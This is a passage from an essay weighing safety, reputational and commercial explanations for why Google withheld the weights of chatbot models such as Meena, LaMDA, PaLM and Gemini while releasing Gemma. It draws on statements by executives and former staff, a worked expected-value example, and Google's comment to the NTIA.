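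In its comment to the NTIA, Google described sharing weights on request and acknowledged that this allows some independent analysis, but its example was Meta's OPT, not a model of its own. A company worried only about strangers misusing PaLM could have given the weights to a few universities, though with some risk of a leak like the one Meta had with LLaMA.

### What people at Google said before and after ChatGPT

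Former employees and executives have said a lot about Google's caution in launching a chatbot or opening a tool to the public, but none of the statements below explicitly mentions weights.

The most useful statement predates ChatGPT, so it was not an excuse for falling behind it. In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, told the Associated Press that the company did not want people to be able to mass-produce material "without any controls", at least "not at this stage". This position fits Google's later release of Bard, which had controls that a downloaded model lacks. But Google had released Flan-T5 in October 2022, and anyone could use that without controls. He must have meant more capable systems, or perhaps image generators, which were also in the news. He added that it would not be responsible for Google to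 be "the people driving that". This reads as a reluctance to go first, which is consistent with Google releasing Bard a few months after ChatGPT.

Sundar Pichai gave a similar account on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said that the version of LaMDA he saw was "a lot more toxic" than Google could have released, and that years of measuring search quality had given the company a higher standard. He said Google restricted AI Test Kitchen because it had no version of LaMDA fully trained with human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and a program adjusts the weights to favour the answers they prefer. If he is right about the toxicity, it was a stronger reason to withhold the weights than to restrict the app, because Google could filter the app. Pichai did not draw that conclusion, and he was defending his own decision with hindsight.

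In Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He was admitting a mistake, which makes him more believable than someone defending one. "Dumb things" also sounds more like a concern about reputation than about safety. In the same answer, Brin said that Google had underinvested after publishing the Transformer paper in 2017 and had not taken the technology seriously enough. This weakens the commercial explanation, because Google is unlikely to have withheld Meena's weights in 2020 for their commercial value if its leaders had not yet recognized that value.

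Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who said that Google had refused a limited release of Meena over safety and fairness, gave another reason in October 2023. He told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that the main obstacles had been public relations and the memory of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The two accounts could both be true, because a racist reply would break Google's principles and also bring bad press. Executives could have given the first reason while thinking mostly of the second. Nemade was convinced that Google would not have released the technology without pressure from OpenAI.

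When asked on the No Priors episode *Your AI Friends Have Awoken* (2023) why Google had not released LaMDA, Noam Shazeer guessed that large companies weigh the risk of a product that can say anything against "how much you have to gain from it", while a startup has less to lose. He also complained that a big company's assistant has to avoid offending anybody, like the Queen of England, and ends up boring.

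His reasoning applies even more strongly to weights. Publishing LaMDA would have earned Google no subscriptions and no search traffic, and it could not have taken the file back after a scandal. This is an extension of Shazeer's argument, though, and he offered even the original as a guess. At the time he was running Character.AI, whose selling point was that its chatbots were not boring. (He later went back to Google. In August 2026 Axios quoted a former colleague who counted him among the leaders of Gemini who had left.)

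### The claim that Google was protecting its revenue

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told The Washington Post in May 2023 that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue and had reacted only when it faced a real threat from outside (*Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*). "It's not that they were cautious," he said. Suleyman had left Google the year before, and he launched a rival chatbot, Pi, the week he made these comments.

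He told the story differently after becoming head of AI at Microsoft. In ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*, he recalls that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who thought LaMDA would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business. The other half saw it as the future of search. This version is more plausible, since a large company rarely has one opinion, but it undercuts his first claim, because if half of his colleagues raised safety objections, some of Google's caution was real. The safety objections may still have prevailed because they suited the people who worried about search.

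The most specific allegation came in August 2026 from Thibault Sottiaux, who had worked at DeepMind for six years and now leads engineering on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. 凤凰网's *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports on his X post. According to the article, he said that DeepMind had built a product similar to ChatGPT, called LMChat, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and that it was shelved because it might compete with Google Search. He added that Google had a rule against DeepMind launching anything that might disrupt Google's existing business.

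If that rule existed, it is the clearest evidence that Google held back a chatbot for money. It would also help explain why DeepMind never released the weights of Gopher or Chinchilla, since anyone who had them could have built the chatbot that DeepMind was not allowed to launch. But the claim rests on one man's recollection nearly five years after the events, and he works for Google's main competitor. It also concerns only DeepMind, not the Google teams that built LaMDA and PaLM. Jeff Dean has given a milder explanation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). He said Google did not launch its early chatbot because people inside the company thought it was no better than Search.

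Suleyman, Sottiaux and Shazeer each had a competing product when they spoke, and Pichai and Ghahramani had Google's conduct to defend. Statements against the speaker's own interest therefore carry more weight. Brin conceded that Google had been too timid, and Suleyman, though a competitor, conceded that people had raised safety concerns. The testimony as a whole suggests that Google launched late out of concern for its reputation, for safety and for its search business. It is much weaker evidence of why Google kept withholding PaLM's weights after it started selling PaLM.

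### The case that withholding was right

The best argument for withholding weights is that a release cannot be undone, and in April 2022 not even Google knew everything PaLM could do. A company that withholds weights can still publish them later. This argument doesn't require proof that PaLM was dangerous. Google made it to the NTIA in 2024, warning that some of a model's abilities may become apparent only after many people have started using it, and that by then a developer of open weights has no central way to reduce the risk.

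A small calculation shows why waiting can be right even if a model is probably harmless. The numbers are invented. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, publishing the weights does 10 units of good, beyond whatever good an API would do. If it is dangerous, publishing them does 100 units of harm. On average, publishing now is worth:

**0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5**

Now suppose the company offers the model through an API for a year, finds out which kind it is, and publishes the weights only if it is safe. The delay reduces the benefit from 10 units to 8. Waiting is then worth:

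**0.95 × 8 = 7.6**

Publishing at once would do more good than harm on average, but waiting would be better because it would let the company catch the one model in twenty that would cause a disaster.

Control over a hosted model lets a company respond to problems after release. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, users reported false and sometimes unhinged answers, and the company introduced new limits such as shorter conversations, Fox Business reported. Microsoft could do this only because it ran the model itself, as was also true of OpenAI when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

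Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI after Google would not launch their chatbot. Parents of children who killed or harmed themselves after using Character.AI's bots are suing the company and both founders, according to the American news programme 60 Minutes. A former Google employee familiar with its responsible-AI group told the programme, "This is the harm we were trying to prevent." The courts have yet to decide what caused these deaths and injuries, but the remark suggests that at least some people at Google were worried about people's safety as well as bad publicity. Character.AI offered its bots as an online service, so keeping a model on a company's servers was not enough to prevent harm, though it does let the company restrict or withdraw the service.

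### What Google did later

Critics can reply that Google's own behaviour casts doubt on its caution. The Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that, after ChatGPT, Google relaxed its requirements for launching experimental AI tools to smaller groups. The Post also cited a Bloomberg report that employees had objected to the launch of Bard and to the lower standards on some test scores for experimental products. ChatGPT had raised the commercial cost of delay without making Google's chatbot safer.

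Google's decisions about demos show that safety was at most one consideration, and that the company was willing to give it less weight when a competitor got ahead. Google set about 20 policy priorities for Bard, which one employee called "reasonably clear and relatively robust". Others thought the scoring was largely for show and said the public would benefit more if Google let outside experts examine the model.

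Google's haste in releasing Bard does not show that its safety concerns about releasing weights were insincere, because it kept the weights private under the same pressure. The safety and commercial explanations both predict that decision, so it does not favor either one.

The invented calculation justifies a delay but not a permanent refusal, which suggests a better test is whether the company eventually published the weights. In the example, a company that waits and then never publishes a safe model gets nothing from the weights, which is worse than the 4.5 units from publishing them at once. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full after nine months, whereas Google never published the weights of Meena, LaMDA, PaLM or PaLM 2.

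Google later applied much the same logic to other developers, suggesting to the NTIA that those who want to publish their most capable models might first have to offer them through an API or similar service "for an extended period of time without major safety incidents". PaLM 2 was available through an API for more than a year. If it had no major safety incidents in that time, it met the condition, but Google then shut it down instead of releasing its weights. However, Google had described a minimum requirement and did not promise to publish every model that met it.

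### Gemma and the comment to the NTIA

On 21 February 2024 Google released the weights of two language models called Gemma, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each came in a basic version and a version tuned to follow instructions, so developers could download a chatbot from Google for the first time since the company withheld Meena.

Before releasing Gemma, Google tested what a malicious user could do with its weights. It fine-tuned the base model to behave as badly as possible, then measured how much the result could help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it could copy itself without human help. Google reported no results of concern. It also said it had held Gemma to a higher standard than its private models because it would have fewer ways to fix problems after release.

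These tests help the safety argument explain why Google released the larger Gemma but withheld the smallest PaLM, which was probably less capable. The two models were about the same size, and Google said the larger Gemma rivalled many leading systems. A defender of Google can fairly argue that in 2022 the company had no established way of measuring these dangers, and that by 2024 Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, so Gemma added less risk. These points explain why Google waited until 2024 to release a small chatbot, but not why the small PaLM stayed closed once the tests existed.

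Google's managers gave the press business reasons for releasing Gemma. Tris Warkentin, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, hoped to "reengage the third-party developer community" and make Google's models an industry standard, according to *Google Is Giving Away Some of the AI That Powers Chatbots*, a New York Times article reprinted by WRAL TechWire. Luke Sernau had recommended almost exactly this in his leaked memo ten months earlier, though there is no sign that the memo prompted the release. Google had no plans to give away Gemini, its best model, and had begun charging for the most powerful version that same month. The article points out that Gemini, being more effective, could also do more harm, and that an online service is easier to control. Safety and commercial value were again both reasons to withhold the same model.

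The release of Gemma is evidence against reputation as Google's main reason for withholding weights. Misuse of an open model could embarrass its developer, as Google told the NTIA, but the company released a chatbot under its own name that anyone could download and alter. It relied partly on a licence that bans harmful uses, as BigScience had with BLOOM.

Google's comment to the NTIA is its fullest statement about open weights. In it, Google supported a "very high safety threshold" for the weights of the most advanced models, but said this was "not because existing models are inherently dangerous". Its concern was future models. By March 2024, existing models included Gemini Ultra, which was far more capable than PaLM, so Google's view was that even models stronger than PaLM were not inherently dangerous. That makes it harder to argue that PaLM was, although nobody could have been so sure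 in April 2022.

Asked about legal and business issues, Google listed three reasons for a company to be wary of open models, in this order: intellectual property might leak, the models might be misused, and the company's reputation might suffer. It also cited research showing that people can extract training data easily from open models and sometimes even from closed ones, which supports the idea that privacy was an obstacle for a model like Meena. The order of the list may mean nothing, and Google was writing to a regulator about companies in general. Elsewhere in the comment, it asked the government to be cautious about restricting releases and to hold the companies closest to the end user responsible for misuse. Even so, Google has acknowledged that safety, reputation and commercial secrecy are all reasons to keep weights private.

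### Gemini in late 2026

Google has kept to this division. In June 2026 it announced a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*). Two months later Gemma passed a billion downloads (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026, *Inside the Gemmaverse*). In November 2026 Google DeepMind's *Gemma* web page listed Gemma as the company's only family of open language models and showed Gemini separately. Google has apparently not released the weights of any Gemini model.

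The newest Gemini models do not help distinguish between the explanations, because they are both Google's most valuable models and potentially its most dangerous. The older models are more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights have been public since 2025, are almost certainly more capable than the first Gemini models of 2023. Publishing the weights of one of those early Gemini models now would give criminals little that they cannot already download. Google would also lose few sales, because customers have moved on to newer versions.

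The risks of misuse and lost sales do not explain very well why the oldest Gemini models are still closed. A wish to protect trade secrets might. Google DeepMind describes Gemma as built from the same technology as Gemini, and releasing the full Gemini models could reveal parts of that technology that Google still uses. The rights to the training text might also explain it, or Google may see no benefit in publishing a model it has stopped selling.
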